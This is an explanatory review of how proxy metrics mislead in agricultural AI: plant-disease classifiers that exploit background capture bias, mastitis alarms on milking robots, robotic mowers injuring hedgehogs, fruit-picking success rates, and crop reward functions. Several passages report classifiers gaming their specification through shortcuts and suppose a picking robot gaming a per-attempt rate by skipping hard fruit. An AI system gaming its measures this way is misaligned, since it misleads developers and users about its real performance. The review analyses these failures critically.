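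Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, tested how well a model could do without seeing the leaf. Noyan trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on eight pixels from each image, four at the corners and four at the midpoints of the sides. These pixels show no disease symptoms, yet the model classified 49.0% of the test images correctly. Random guessing among the 38 classes would get 2.6%. The same procedure on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on uniform backgrounds, gave 11.7%, where guessing gives 10%.

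The 2.6% baseline is slightly too low because it treats PlantVillage's classes as equal in size, which they aren't. But no class contains close to half the images, so correcting the baseline would still leave most of the gap.

Noyan attributes the result to *capture bias*, the traces that the camera, the light and the photographer's habits leave in the pictures. Suppose a photographer takes pictures of blighted potato leaves on a cloudy afternoon and healthy ones on a sunny morning. Brightness then predicts disease throughout the collection, including the test images, because researchers usually make a test set by holding back a random share of the same photographs. A classifier can get a perfect score from brightness alone, without learning what blight looks like. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*.

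Cutting out the background doesn't remove capture bias, because the same light fell on the leaf. In an early PlantVillage study, Mohanty and colleagues found that removing the backgrounds lowered accuracy by less than 1%, but accuracy fell from 99% to 31% on pictures from other online collections. Noyan also trained a model on a single number per image, its blur. The model reached 11.7% accuracy using the blur of the whole image, 10.0% using the leaf and 10.8% using the background, so the leaf carried about as much of the bias as the background. This is weaker evidence than the eight-pixel test, because unequal class sizes could account for a good part of accuracies this low.

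A classifier that scores well by exploiting capture bias is gaming its specification. However, Noyan's experiment shows only that the shortcut exists, because the model was given just eight background pixels and had nothing else to use.

### How far ordinary classifiers rely on the background

In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026) looked for the shortcut in networks trained on whole images. They trained four standard image networks on each of eight plant datasets, then tested them on patches of 20 by 20 pixels cut from the corners and centre of each test image. These patches contained mostly background. The table shows average accuracy for six of the datasets.

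| Dataset | Task | Random guessing | Whole images | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | Crop or weed | 50.0% | 92.2% | 91.1% |
| OpenSprayer | Weed detection | 50.0% | 93.4% | 70.2% |
| DeepWeeds | Weed species | 11.1% | 68.1% | 51.7% |
| Cassava | Disease | 20.0% | 71.3% | 33.6% |
| PlantVillage | Disease | 6.7% | 87.5% | 12.9% |
| PlantDoc | Disease | 3.7% | 44.0% | 3.7% |

The WeedCrop row is partly an artefact of unequal class sizes. When one class is much larger than the others, a network can score well by always giving the most common answer, even if it has learned nothing useful. Dalal and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the four most affected datasets, with equal numbers of images from each class. Accuracy fell to about the level of guessing for the networks on DeepWeeds and for two of the four on WeedCrop. It dropped only modestly on OpenSprayer, so those networks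 had in fact learned something about the surroundings.

PlantVillage wasn't among the four. Its 12.9% may come entirely from unequal class sizes, or it may understate the problem, since a tiny patch enlarged to fill the frame looks nothing like the images the network trained on. Noyan's 49% measures how well the background alone predicts the class, but nobody has yet measured well how much an ordinary PlantVillage classifier relies on the background.

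### Attempts at a cure

Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026), in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection*, tried to reduce a network's reliance on image backgrounds. They first trained it in the usual way on 20,638 PlantVillage images in 15 classes, then continued training on an equal mixture of original images, leaves on a black background, and leaves on random noise. The network then scored 98.97% on original images, 96.62% on leaves alone and 23.58% on backgrounds alone.

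All three scores were measured after the extra training, so they can't show that the training reduced the network's reliance on the background. The 23.58% score is still above the 15.5% it would get by always naming the largest class, though leaf outlines that remained after the masking may explain some of the difference. The high leaf-only score doesn't rule out capture bias, which affects the leaf too. Photographs from a different source would have been a better test.

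Another November 2026 study, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi's *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, tries to diagnose classifiers' reliance on image backgrounds, not to reduce it. It tested 48,013 pairings of a network unit with a visual property of the background patches, such as texture or edge strength, and confirmed 27.4% of them. The confirmation rate was highest for a sugarcane dataset with moderate background reliance and lowest for the cassava dataset, where reliance was high. Counting units that respond to recognisable background features is therefore a poor way to identify classifiers that depend on the background.

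In *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset*, Wang (2026) trained a detector on 3,288 images showing six grape diseases. The people who labelled the images had drawn boxes around individual spots or patches for five of the diseases, but mostly around whole leaves for mosaic virus, the disease the detector scored best on. Wang then ran the detector on 5,156 pictures of cassava, maize and tomato. It drew 12,221 boxes and labelled 65.7% of them mosaic virus, although that disease made up only 4.9% of the training boxes.

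Wang shrank the mosaic virus boxes and retrained the detector. False alarms on the grape-free pictures fell by 66%, but average precision for mosaic virus on the grape test images also fell, from 0.76 to 0.46. Part of that drop may be because small boxes are harder to match. Even so, a developer choosing between the two versions by test score would have picked the one with more false alarms.

Because Wang changed only one thing and the detector's behaviour changed as a result, this is stronger evidence of gaming than the background studies provide, although it comes from a laboratory rather than a detector in use. Uneven boxes can strengthen a shortcut, but something else determines where it forms. Wang also enlarged the boxes for black rot, the disease with the smallest ones, to see whether this would create the same shortcut, but the detector drew no false black rot boxes on the grape-free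 pictures.

### How milking robots detect mastitis

Mastitis is inflammation of the udder, usually from a bacterial infection. In *clinical* mastitis the milk looks watery or bloody, or has flakes or clots in it, while in *subclinical* mastitis it looks normal. In a conventional milking parlour, a person can squirt out the first few streams of milk and look at them. Cows visit a milking robot whenever they choose, often with nobody there, so the robot has to rely on sensors.

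The milk's *electrical conductivity* is the most widely used signal for detecting mastitis, according to *Machine learning-based clinical mastitis detection in dairy cows* (2025). Hogeveen, Kamphuis and colleagues explain in *Sensors and Clinical Mastitis* (2010) that a healthy udder keeps sodium and chloride much lower in milk than in blood. Infection makes the blood vessels leakier and damages the cell junctions and ion pumps that maintain this difference, which changes the milk's salt content and therefore its conductivity.

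Conductivity also varies with the milk's temperature and fat content, so a single fixed limit works poorly. Mastitis occurs in individual quarters of the udder, so the software can compare one quarter with the others or with its own recent average. Many systems also track milk yield, which drops in a sick cow, and milk temperature, which may rise. The default settings on robots from the Dutch manufacturer Lely flag a cow if, for example, her daily yield changes by 20% or her milk's conductivity differs by 20% from its three-day average.

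A flagged cow goes on a list for the farmer to check. Researchers judge these lists by recall, here the share of sick cows that the robot flags, and by *specificity*, the share of healthy cows that it leaves off. A lower alarm threshold raises recall and lowers specificity.

### Choices that raise the reported figures

Hogeveen and colleagues compared sixteen papers on mastitis detection published since 1992. The table shows five of the tests.

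| Year and farms | Time window | Healthy comparison group | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992, one research farm | 14 days | Screened by bacterial culture and cell count | 100% | not given |
| 2001, one research farm | 7 days | Never had clinical mastitis; also screened by culture and cell count | 100% | 99.8% |
| 2001, four semi-research farms | 4 days | No mastitis during the study; also screened by cell count | 67% | 97.9% |
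| 2010, three commercial farms | Same milking | Any milk that looked normal | 47.4% | 99.0% |
| 2010, nine commercial farms | Under 1 day | No mastitis seen within two weeks | 40.0% | 99.0% |

The *time window* is the maximum time between an alarm and a case of mastitis for the two to count as a match. Suppose a robot flags a cow on Monday, the farmer finds normal milk, and clots appear on Friday. A researcher using a 24-hour window records a false alarm and a missed case, while one using a seven-day window records a success. An early warning can be useful, but a farmer who has checked the cow and found nothing will probably think the alarm was wrong. Hogeveen and colleagues recommend a window of at most 48 hours. They say it should be extremely narrow if the robot diverts abnormal milk automatically, because the decision applies to that milking.

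The choice of healthy cows matters because those with subclinical infections are the hardest to classify. Researchers who admit only cows with clean cultures and low cell counts remove most of the likely false alarms before the test begins. Bausewein, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity and Specificity for the Detection of Clinical Mastitis*, studied four makes of robot in ordinary herds. On three of them, cows with low cell counts at their last two monthly tests had about five times the odds of correctly staying off the alarm list as cows whose counts were high both times. Leaving the cows with high counts out of a test would raise the robot's specificity without any change to the robot.

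The definition of a mastitis case also affects an alarm's score. Researchers can count every cow with visibly abnormal milk, only those a vet treated, or only those with clots in two out of three consecutive milkings. The stricter definitions leave out mild and passing cases, which are harder to detect.

The tests in the table differ in several ways, so they can't show how much each choice contributes. One 2010 test on a research farm matched alarms to the same milking and still reached 86.9% recall. A recent field study, *Performance of a Sensor-Based Health Monitoring System* (Pries, Nankemann and colleagues, 2026), shows the effect of the time window on its own. It followed 102 mastitis alerts on nine German farms, only one of which used a milking robot. The alerts came from smaXtec, which tracks temperature and movement with a sensor in the cow's stomach. On the day of sampling, 21 of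 the 102 cows had clinical mastitis, so 20.6% of the alerts were right. Counting the 19 other cows that developed it over the next four days raises the figure to 39.2%.

People chose the windows and definitions, so none of this is gaming. When those choices don't match farm conditions, the published scores are a poor proxy for how useful the alarm will be. The problem has persisted since 2010. *Application of precision livestock farming*, a review from March 2026, covers 49 articles on mastitis algorithms in which recall ranges from 26% to 98% and specificity from 40% to 99.8%.

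### What the robots found in Bavaria

Mastitis alarms looked much worse in a test by Bausewein and colleagues. Between September 2019 and August 2020, technicians visited 114 Bavarian farms with milking robots from four manufacturers. They downloaded each robot's data, then examined every milking cow, counting any visibly abnormal milk as clinical mastitis. Of the about 7,000 cows analyzed, 239 had it. For each make, the table uses the alarm list with the highest recall. The last two columns are calculated from the study's figures.

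| Make | Cows | With clinical mastitis | Recall | Specificity | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeLaval | 1,831 | 70 | 61.4% | 89.3% | 43 | 188 |
| GEA | 1,616 | 54 | 75.9% | 79.2% | 41 | 325 |
| Lely | 2,076 | 78 | 78.2% | 86.2% | 61 | 276 |
| Lemmer-Fullwood | 1,545 | 37 | 67.6% | 92.2% | 25 | 118 |

Altogether, the robots flagged 170 sick cows and 907 healthy ones, and missed 69 sick ones. About one alarm in six was correct. On an average farm, the list contained eight healthy cows and one or two sick ones.

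Bausewein and colleagues call the detection of sick cows satisfactory. They count three of the four robot makes as reaching 80% recall, a target from the research literature, because the 95% confidence intervals for those three include 80%. None of the measured figures is that high. Lemmer-Fullwood qualifies with 67.6% because the technicians found only 37 sick cows on its farms, which widens the interval to between 50.2% and 82.0%. This rule makes it easier for a robot to pass when a study examines fewer sick cows.

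The false alarms may overstate how badly the systems failed, because these lists warn of udder problems in general and none of the manufacturers supplied a definition of clinical mastitis. Some of the 907 cows probably had subclinical infections that a farmer would want to know about. The study also left out optional sensors that might have improved the results.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very specific detector produces mostly false alarms when the disease is rare. If *p* is the share of cases that are really mastitis, *r* is recall and *s* is specificity, then

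share of alarms that are right = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*))

Hogeveen and colleagues estimate that there are about four cases of clinical mastitis per 10,000 milkings. They ask for at least 80% recall and 99% specificity, which is better than any of the Bavarian robots achieved. Over 10,000 milkings, a detector that just met these minimums would detect an average of 3.2 of the four cases. It would also flag 1% of the 9,996 healthy milkings, giving about 100 false alarms, so about 3% of its alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct at the same recall, specificity would have to be about 99.97%.

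The Bavarian robots had lower specificity, yet 16% of their alarms were correct because 3.4% of the cows in that study had mastitis, 85 times the rate per milking. The technicians counted every cow whose milk looked abnormal on the day, including many mild cases, so the case definition affects the base rate as well as the recall.

Overall accuracy hides the problem, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 96.6% of the Bavarian cows. In *A Literature Review of Modeling Approaches*, Ozella, Brotto Rebuli and colleagues (2023) reviewed 60 articles that model data from farms with milking robots and found that health prediction studies often handle the imbalance between sick and healthy cows inadequately. A false alarm is simply an error, but choosing a detector by its accuracy would mean relying on a poor proxy.

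### What the ISO standard asks for

ISO 20966, *Automatic milking installations* (2007), is still current. A University of Wisconsin outline (2021) lists detecting abnormal milk among the standard's functional requirements, and Annex C of the standard contains numerical targets.

Published accounts agree that the annex gives 99% for specificity but disagree about recall. Bausewein et al. give 70%, Hogeveen et al. and Ozella et al. give 80%, and *In-Line Detection of Clinical Mastitis by Identifying Clots in Milk* (2023) gives 90%. Bausewein et al. cite the published standard and the others cite its final draft, so 70% is probably the published figure. This doesn't explain why papers citing the same draft report both 80% and 90%.

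Whichever figure is right, it doesn't seem to be binding. The table of contents published by DIN, the German standards institute, labels Annex C "informative", which in ISO standards means guidance. It also describes the annex as an example of evaluation methods. The annex concerns milk that is abnormal because of blood or changes in consistency, which is narrower than mastitis. A manufacturer can presumably comply with the standard without reaching 99% specificity, and none of the four in Bavaria reached it.

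### Discarded milk and ignored alarms

If a farmer lets the robot divert milk whenever it raises an alarm, good milk goes to waste. In Bavaria, 13% of the healthy cows were on the alarm lists.

False alarms can also lead to unnecessary treatment. In the smaXtec study, farmers gave drugs to 39 of the 62 cows that had an alert but no clinical mastitis. Most received only anti-inflammatories, but seven received antibiotics. Some of these treatments may have prevented mastitis, in which case those alerts were more useful than they appeared. Still, German guidelines allow treatment of subclinical mastitis during lactation only in special cases, and the European Union is trying to halve antibiotic sales for farm animals by 2030.

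*Biosensors in precision livestock farming in dairy production*, a review from March 2026, warns that repeated false alarms can lead farmers to ignore alerts. An alarm helps find a sick cow only if the farmer checks it, so the share of sick cows found through alarms is the robot's recall multiplied by the share of true alarms checked. If a robot has 78% recall and the farmer checks half of its true alarms, the farmer finds 39% of the sick cows this way. Lowering the alarm threshold would raise the robot's measured recall, but it could reduce the number of sick cows found if the extra alarms discouraged the farmer from checking. The review recommends telling farmers the recall, the specificity and how many alerts to expect at the real frequency of disease.

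Robots may also change what farmers count as mastitis. In interviews for *Dairy farmers’ considerations for antimicrobial treatment of clinical mastitis* (2024), Canadian farmers said robots are worse at detecting flakes in milk. One used to treat every cow with flakes but gradually stopped after switching to robots, because "you do not see all the pieces, and the cows are fine". The change saves antibiotics if those cows recover on their own, but if some don't, the farmer has begun to judge udder health by what the robot can measure.

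### Whether an imperfect alarm is worth having

An imperfect robot alarm can still be useful, because without it nobody may check the milk. People miss cases too. Bausewein and colleagues cite an estimate that human milkers find about 80% of clinical mastitis cases, which is not far above the rate for the best robots in Bavaria. In the smaXtec study, five of the eight severe cases triggered an alert before the farmer could diagnose them.

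False alarms also do little harm if someone examines the cow before doing anything else. A robot that milks 60 cows up to three times a day takes about eight weeks to complete 10,000 milkings. At 99% specificity, the 100 false alarms over that period come to roughly two a day, compared with 18 a day at 90%.

*In-Line Detection of Clinical Mastitis by Identifying Clots in Milk* puts the cost of a clinical case between $65 and $930. If finding a case saved that entire cost, checking would break even at roughly $2 to $29 per alarm with 32 alarms for every case found, as in the 10,000-milking example. With about six alarms per case, as in Bavaria, the range is roughly $10 to $147. The real limits are lower because early treatment saves only part of the cost. At the bottom of these ranges, going into the barn to find and examine a cow may well cost more than it saves.

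Recall and specificity don't show what would have happened to the same cows without an alarm. A trial could test this by randomly choosing which cows' alarms the farmer sees. Examiners who couldn't see the alarms would check every cow on a fixed schedule, and the researchers would compare days of illness, severe cases, drug use, discarded milk and hours of work between the two groups. The trial would need a rule for revealing hidden alarms about dangerously ill cows. Existing field studies fall short of this. Pries and colleagues followed only cows with alerts, so they couldn't measure recall. Bausewein and colleagues examined whole herds but visited each farm once, so they couldn't tell whether the alarms led to earlier treatment.

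## Coverage as a target for mowers and fruit-picking robots

Unlike a mastitis alarm, which the farmer has to act on, robotic mowers and fruit pickers do the job themselves. People usually judge them by *coverage*, which is the share of the lawn a mower has cut or the share of the ripe fruit a picking robot has picked.

A mower can get a perfect coverage score even if it injures a hedgehog, because coverage doesn't measure harm to animals. A fruit-picking robot can score well because its developers excluded the hardest-to-pick fruit from the count. Both results come from the measure people chose rather than from an algorithm gaming it.

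### Why mowers run at night

Many robotic mowers drive in a straight line until they meet the lawn's edge or an obstacle, then turn and set off in a new direction. They spend much of their time on grass they have already cut. If the passes fall at random, then

coverage ≈ 1 − e^(−k)

where k is the total area the mower has passed over divided by the area of the lawn. Passing over the equivalent of three lawns gives 95% coverage, but 99% takes about 4.6. The last few percent take hours, so an owner who wants an even lawn has a reason to let the machine run all night.

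German noise rules ban other garden machines at night and on Sundays, but robotic mowers are quiet enough to be exempt, as Berger (2023) explains in *Occurrence and Characteristics of Cut Injuries in Hedgehogs in Germany*. The mowers also run unattended. Hedgehogs are nocturnal and often feed on lawns, and their numbers are falling in several western European countries. Hedgehog injuries from robotic mowers are probably the best-studied side effect of any garden or farm robot.

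### 216 collisions with dead hedgehogs

In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021) drove 18 models of mower into hedgehogs that had died in Danish rescue centres. The 70 animals fell into four weight classes, from dependent juveniles under 200 g to large adults of 900 g or more. The team tested each model on one animal from each class in three positions: on its side with its back to the mower, on its side with its belly to the mower, and standing facing the mower. The table gives the study's damage scale, with totals calculated from its results.

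| Category | What happened | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mower turned away without touching the hedgehog | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | It nudged or tipped the hedgehog, then turned away | 107 |
| 3 | It drove onto the hedgehog without breaking the skin | 28 |
| 4 | It drove onto the hedgehog and injured it | 45 |
| A | It passed over a juvenile lying below the blades and left no visible injury | 36 |

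No mower detected a hedgehog without touching it, not even the models with cameras or ultrasonic sensors. Category 4 injuries ranged from small punctures to severed legs and a partial decapitation. Even a puncture can kill a hedgehog if the wound becomes infected.

The study reports that no mower detected the juveniles under 200 g. Its counts don't quite fit this, because two models each had ten results in categories 1 and 2 but only nine collisions with heavier animals. Most of the juveniles escaped because they were lower than the blades. However, the researchers had set every mower to its highest cutting height to spare the test lawn. An owner who likes short grass would set the blades lower.

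The models differed enormously. The table shows six of them, without the category A results.

| Model | Blades | Touched and turned away | Drove over, skin unbroken | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardena Sileno Life | Pivoting | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Husqvarna Automower 450X | Pivoting | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Honda Miimo HRM 40 Live | Pivoting | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Stiga Autoclip 530 SG | Fixed | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Stihl iMow 422PC | Fixed | 2 | 0 | 8 |
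| Honda Miimo HRM 3000 | Pivoting | 0 | 1 | 8 |

The Stiga mower drove onto the hedgehog every time. Safety rules require a mower's blades to stop when something lifts the machine, and in seven of the nine collisions the hedgehog's skin stayed unbroken. Rasmussen and colleagues count cases like these as meeting this requirement. It constrains the blades but doesn't stop a mower from driving over an animal, and a live hedgehog might have been bruised.

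The 45 injuries are harder to classify. Where a lift sensor failed to react, the cause was partly an ordinary malfunction. But the sensor's sensitivity is also a design choice, like the detection threshold on a weed sprayer, and a high coverage figure gives a designer no reason to improve it.

### Which design features help

Mowers with fixed blades injured the hedgehog in 54% of collisions, compared with 14% for those with pivoting blades, which fold away when they hit something harder than grass. Models with skid plates, which shield the blades from below, caused one injury in 38 collisions, and front-wheel-drive models caused one in 29.

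These comparisons are weaker than they look. The statistical test treated every collision as independent, although the same few machines produced them. All four models with skid plates were Husqvarnas, so the plates' effect can't be separated from that of other features Husqvarna mowers share. The three front-wheel-drive models all had pivoting blades, so those two effects can't be separated either. The Honda HRM 3000 also had pivoting blades but was among the worst mowers in the study.

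Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) followed up with 19 models in *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*. After allowing for differences between individual models, they found no clear benefit from any of these features. Only two of the mowers had fixed blades, though, so the study could easily have missed an effect of blade type.

The follow-up used hedgehogs of 250 to 600 g in six positions, with the blades at each manufacturer's standard height, so neither study tested the smallest juveniles at a normal cutting height. Again, only some models caused injuries, and the newer designs were generally gentler. One mower turned away before touching the hedgehog but drove over it when the researchers repeated the test. They suspect that in the first test the mower had detected something larger in the background, such as their camera.

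### A proposed safety test

Rasmussen and colleagues used these results to design a standard test, which they want European regulators to adopt. The test replaces the cadavers with two dummies, one 7 cm tall and under 400 g, the other at least 10 cm tall and over 600 g. A mower would hit each dummy 60 times, 20 times in each of three standing positions. It would earn a "safe for hedgehogs" label only if every result fell in categories 0 to 2, and a single category 4 result would make the mower fail the test.

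If a mower gets through ten collisions without an injury, as the Sileno Life did in the first study, its true injury rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). After 120 collisions without an injury, that limit falls to 2.5%.

The label would still be a proxy for hedgehog safety. The smaller dummy represents a young hedgehog that has left its mother, so a mower could pass without being tested on anything the size of a dependent juvenile. The omission has some justification, since reports from the public suggest that mothers and litters usually stay in the nest while people are gardening. But owners would probably take "safe for hedgehogs" to mean all hedgehogs.

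### What live hedgehogs do

Tests on dead hedgehogs can't show whether live ones run away from a mower. In *Facing Danger*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) sent a mower without blades towards 50 live, rehabilitated hedgehogs, twice each. They stopped it half a metre away, or one metre away for the first ten animals.

The hedgehogs ran away in 15 of the 100 encounters. In 43 they stayed upright with their snouts tucked in, as the researchers had placed them. Only one curled up. Young hedgehogs were bolder than adults. Hedgehogs were more cautious at the second encounter, which might mean they learn from a harmless first one.

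A hedgehog can run at up to 50 m a minute, and Husqvarna lists top speeds of 21 to 39 m a minute for its mowers. So most of these hedgehogs could have escaped but stayed put. But some might have moved in the last half metre, and 35 of the 50 were hand-raised orphans that had probably never seen a mower.

### How often it happens

None of these experiments measures how many hedgehogs mowers injure. That number depends on three quantities:

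injuries = encounters × share of hedgehogs that stay in the way × injuries per collision

The live-animal study gives a rough value for the second quantity, and the cadaver tests give the third for each model, but nobody has a good figure for the first. A mower with a 5% injury rate that runs every night in a garden full of hedgehogs could do far more harm than one with an 80% rate in a garden they never visit.

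Rescue centres see only the injured animals. Over 16 months, Berger collected reports from 71 carers in Germany of 370 hedgehogs with cuts. People found at least 60% of the animals more than 12 hours after the accident, and at least 47% of the animals died. Many of the larger centres didn't take part, and nobody knows how many injured hedgehogs die without being found.

The reports also don't establish which tool made the cuts. Berger points out that if trimmers and other noisy machines were mainly responsible, there should be fewer fresh wounds on Sundays, when those machines are banned. There was no significant difference between the days of the week. This suggests that noisy machines weren't the main cause, but only 121 animals were found within 12 hours of being injured, and people may notice more hedgehogs when they are at home.

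Some campaigners have claimed more than the evidence supports. PUBLICUS's *Das Aus für Rasenmähroboter* (2026), a German legal article, argues that wildlife and animal-protection law already prohibits robotic mowing by day as well as by night. It cites Berger's study to claim that electric garden tools, especially robotic mowers, are the main cause of the cuts, but the study didn't establish this. It also states that hedgehogs curl up in response to danger, but this happened once in 100 encounters.

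Weaker claims would be enough to justify switching mowers off at night, because doing so delays the mowing so little. Suppose a mower that runs around the clock passes over three times the lawn's area each day and covers 95% of the grass. Running for only half the day, it would cover 78% in one day and 95% in two, so the owner would wait one extra day for the same coverage.

In September 2026 the district of Ludwigsburg asked owners to switch their mowers off in the evening, at dusk and at night, according to Ludwigsburger Kreiszeitung's *Landratsamt Ludwigsburg* (2026). The Ortenau district is considering a local ban on night mowing but hopes for a national one, Schwarzwälder Bote's *Igel gegen Mähroboter* (2026) reports. A time limit works even if the mower's sensors are poor, but it won't protect animals that are active by day, including fledglings, young hares and some hedgehogs.

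### Which fruit the success rate counts

A picking robot photographs the plant, estimates where each detected fruit is, works out which ones its arm can reach, and tries to pick those. It misses some fruit at every step, but many published success rates include only the fruit it tried to pick.

*A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (Zhu, Arunachalam and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a two-armed robot in commercial orchards in Washington State during the 2025 season. The robot succeeded in 80.0% of 1,738 attempts. That rate doesn't count apples that the software excluded because the arms couldn't reach them, or apples that the camera missed behind leaves. The researchers tested about 250 trees but based the figure on 195 stops, leaving out those where they were still calibrating or tuning the robot. That is reasonable for a prototype, but a grower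 would also have to deal with days when the robot works poorly.

Excluding unreachable fruit can leave out a large share of the fruit a robot detects. *Learning What Can Be Picked* (2026) reports that, for another apple robot, a substantial portion of the detected apples lay outside the arm's reach.

The success rate also depends on how retries are counted. The same group's previous robot had success rates of 80.7% and 79.7% for its two arms, almost identical to the new robot's 80.0%. But the old rates counted an apple as one success however many attempts it took, while the new rate counts each failed attempt, so the new robot may be better than the comparison suggests. Zhu and colleagues call their 80.0% a conservative lower bound on the share of apples picked. This is correct for the apples the robot attempted, but not for all the apples on the tree.

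*CLASP* (Xia, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher score for a blueberry robot, which grasped 23 of 25 clusters, or 92%. In a separate survey of 72 clusters, only 29 were visible to the camera that the robot uses to find them, and leaves and stems hid the rest. If the robot grasped 92% of the visible clusters and found no others, it would grasp about 37% of all clusters. This is only an illustration because the two samples are different, and Xia and colleagues warn against treating 25 attempts as a reliability estimate.

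Their paper compares the 92% with other robots' results, but its footnotes show that the figures are not directly comparable. One strawberry robot's 83% covers only fruit "judged pluckable". Another's result ranges from 50% to 97.1%, depending on how the strawberries were growing.

Laboratory tests let researchers control how well the fruit is hidden. In *HarvestPoint-ACT* (2026), a robot picked fruit held on by magnets. Its success rate fell from 88.5% for the least hidden fruit to 76% for the most hidden, and the time per fruit roughly doubled. *GDA-YOLO11* (2026), which used real citrus on an artificial tree, divides the number of fruit picked by the number "included in the harvesting experiments". The formula is clear, but the result depends on who chose the fruit.

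### Changing the crop before the test

Researchers can also make the plants easier to pick, for instance by removing leaves that hide the fruit. SWEEPER, a European sweet pepper robot, can pick only peppers on the front of the stem. Vision Systems Design's *Autonomous mobile robot aided by 3D vision harvests sweet peppers* gives the robot's success rates in an ordinary commercial crop and in one modified to suit it.

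| Crop | Front-side peppers only | All ripe peppers |
|---|---|---|
| Modified | 62% | 49% |
| Commercial | 31% | 20% |

The same robot scores 62% or 20%, depending on the crop and the count. The abstract of *Development of a sweet pepper harvesting robot* (2020) gives 61% for the best-fit crop conditions and 18% for current ones. Those figures are closest to the top-left and bottom-right cells of the table, so they may differ in both the crop and the count.

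Testing in a modified crop is fair if growers will plant one. *Crop design for improved robotic harvesting* (van Herck, Kurtser and colleagues) proposes designing the crop and its surroundings to fit the robot, as factories do with their workspaces. The grower then pays for any extra pruning or lost yield, and the success rate doesn't include that cost.

### One tree, four success rates

The figures can differ widely within a single picking run. In an invented example, a tree carries 100 ripe apples. The camera finds 70 of them, and the arm can reach 50 of those. The robot tries each of the 50 once and picks 36. It then tries the other 14 again and picks 6, for a total of 42 apples in 64 attempts.

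| What the rate counts | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apples the robot attempted | 42 / 50 | 84% |
| Attempts | 42 / 64 | 66% |
| Apples the camera found | 42 / 70 | 60% |
| Ripe apples on the tree | 42 / 100 | 42% |

All four figures are correct. An engineer improving the gripper needs one of the first two, because the gripper can't pick apples the camera missed. A grower deciding how many pickers to hire needs the last one, because the 84% is a poor proxy for the labour saved. The robot may save much less than 42% of the labour, since a crew still has to visit the tree to pick the remaining 58 apples.

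The per-attempt rate also rewards a robot for skipping difficult apples. If this robot could predict its 14 first-try failures and skip those apples, it would score 100% per attempt but pick only 36 apples. Zhu and colleagues suggest having their robot skip apples it is unlikely to pick, which makes sense when it saves time for easier ones. But a learning algorithm rewarded for its per-attempt rate could game the measure by leaving most of the crop on the tree, though none of these trials reports this.

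### Different repairs for mowers and pickers

The mower's coverage target doesn't account for harm. A mower can cut 100% of the lawn and still run over a hedgehog, so measuring coverage more accurately wouldn't prevent the injury. The owner or manufacturer has to add a separate requirement, such as a ban on night mowing or a test for injuries.

The measure used for the picking robot leaves out the hard part of the job. Developers can fix this by counting all the ripe fruit before the robot starts, without having to think of a new kind of harm. They can also measure the excluded fruit directly. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes a "pickability" study in which researchers moved each gripper to every kiwifruit in an area and judged whether it could pick the fruit, independently of the vision and control software. This separates fruit the robot failed to pick from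 fruit it never could have picked.

A picking robot can have both problems. Zhu and colleagues inspected some of their apples after a month in cold storage. About 34% of the robot-picked apples had lost their stems during picking, and between 12% and 19% had punctures, compared with 6.5% of hand-picked apples. The 80.0% success rate does not measure this damage, and neither would a count of every apple on the tree.

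## Yield and profit as rewards for learning controllers

A controller that learns by reinforcement needs a reward function before it starts learning, whereas people calculate a picking robot's success rate after it has finished. For crops, the reward function usually starts with yield or profit, and the designer then has to decide what else to penalize, how heavily, and over how long a period.

All the results below come from simulated crops, not from fields or working greenhouses. Most of the problems are gaps in formulas that people wrote, rather than tricks that an algorithm found.

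### A reward for wheat

Overweg, Berghuijs and Athanasiadis (2021), in *CROPGYM*, built a training environment around a simulator of Dutch winter wheat. Once a week the controller receives the state of the crop and the past week's weather, then chooses a dose of nitrogen fertiliser from 0 to 120 kg per hectare. Its reward for the week, with every quantity in kg per hectare, is

reward = grain gained − grain an unfertilised crop would have gained − β × nitrogen applied

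The environment gets the middle term by growing a second, unfertilised crop in the same weather, so good weather alone doesn't raise the controller's reward. The weekly gains add up to the final yield over a season, so the total reward is the extra yield that the fertiliser produced, minus β times all the nitrogen used.

Wheat and fertiliser cost about the same per kilogram in the Netherlands, so a β of about 1 reproduces the farmer's own costs. Overweg and colleagues set β to 10 to reduce pollution, so each extra kilogram of nitrogen had to produce at least 10 kg of grain to be worth applying. They tested the controller against the standard Dutch practice of three 60 kg doses, using four seasons it hadn't trained on. The controller scored higher in three seasons, but yielded somewhat less in two of the four because it applied less nitrogen.

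Choosing a β of 10 means deciding how much wheat to give up for cleaner water, but the formula does not measure water quality. It uses nitrogen applied as a proxy for nitrogen that escapes, and the same dose can do very different amounts of harm depending on the soil and the next week's rain.

### Charging for leached nitrate

Nitrate *leaches* when heavy rain washes it below the roots, and from there it can pollute rivers and lakes. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Nitrogen Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Crop Simulations*, charged for it directly. They trained controllers for maize in DSSAT, a widely used crop simulator, with the reward

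reward = w₁ × yield − w₂ × nitrogen applied − w₃ × nitrate leached − w₄ × excess nitrogen

The reward includes the yield term only at harvest. The excess is the season's nitrogen above a threshold. The first three weights were 0.1 and the last was 1, so the reward penalised a kilogram of leached nitrate no more than a kilogram of fertiliser.

In the Iowa simulation, the leaching charge had almost no effect. The learned policy leached 0.12 kg per hectare, which took about 0.01 points off a total of 2,147. In the Florida simulation, which had no irrigation, the policy leached 33 kg and grew 35% more plant matter than a standard plan that used the same 80 kg of nitrogen and leached 65 kg. But the charge for those 33 kg was only 3.3 points out of 620, so most of the incentive to leach less probably came from the yield term, which rewards getting nitrogen into the plant.

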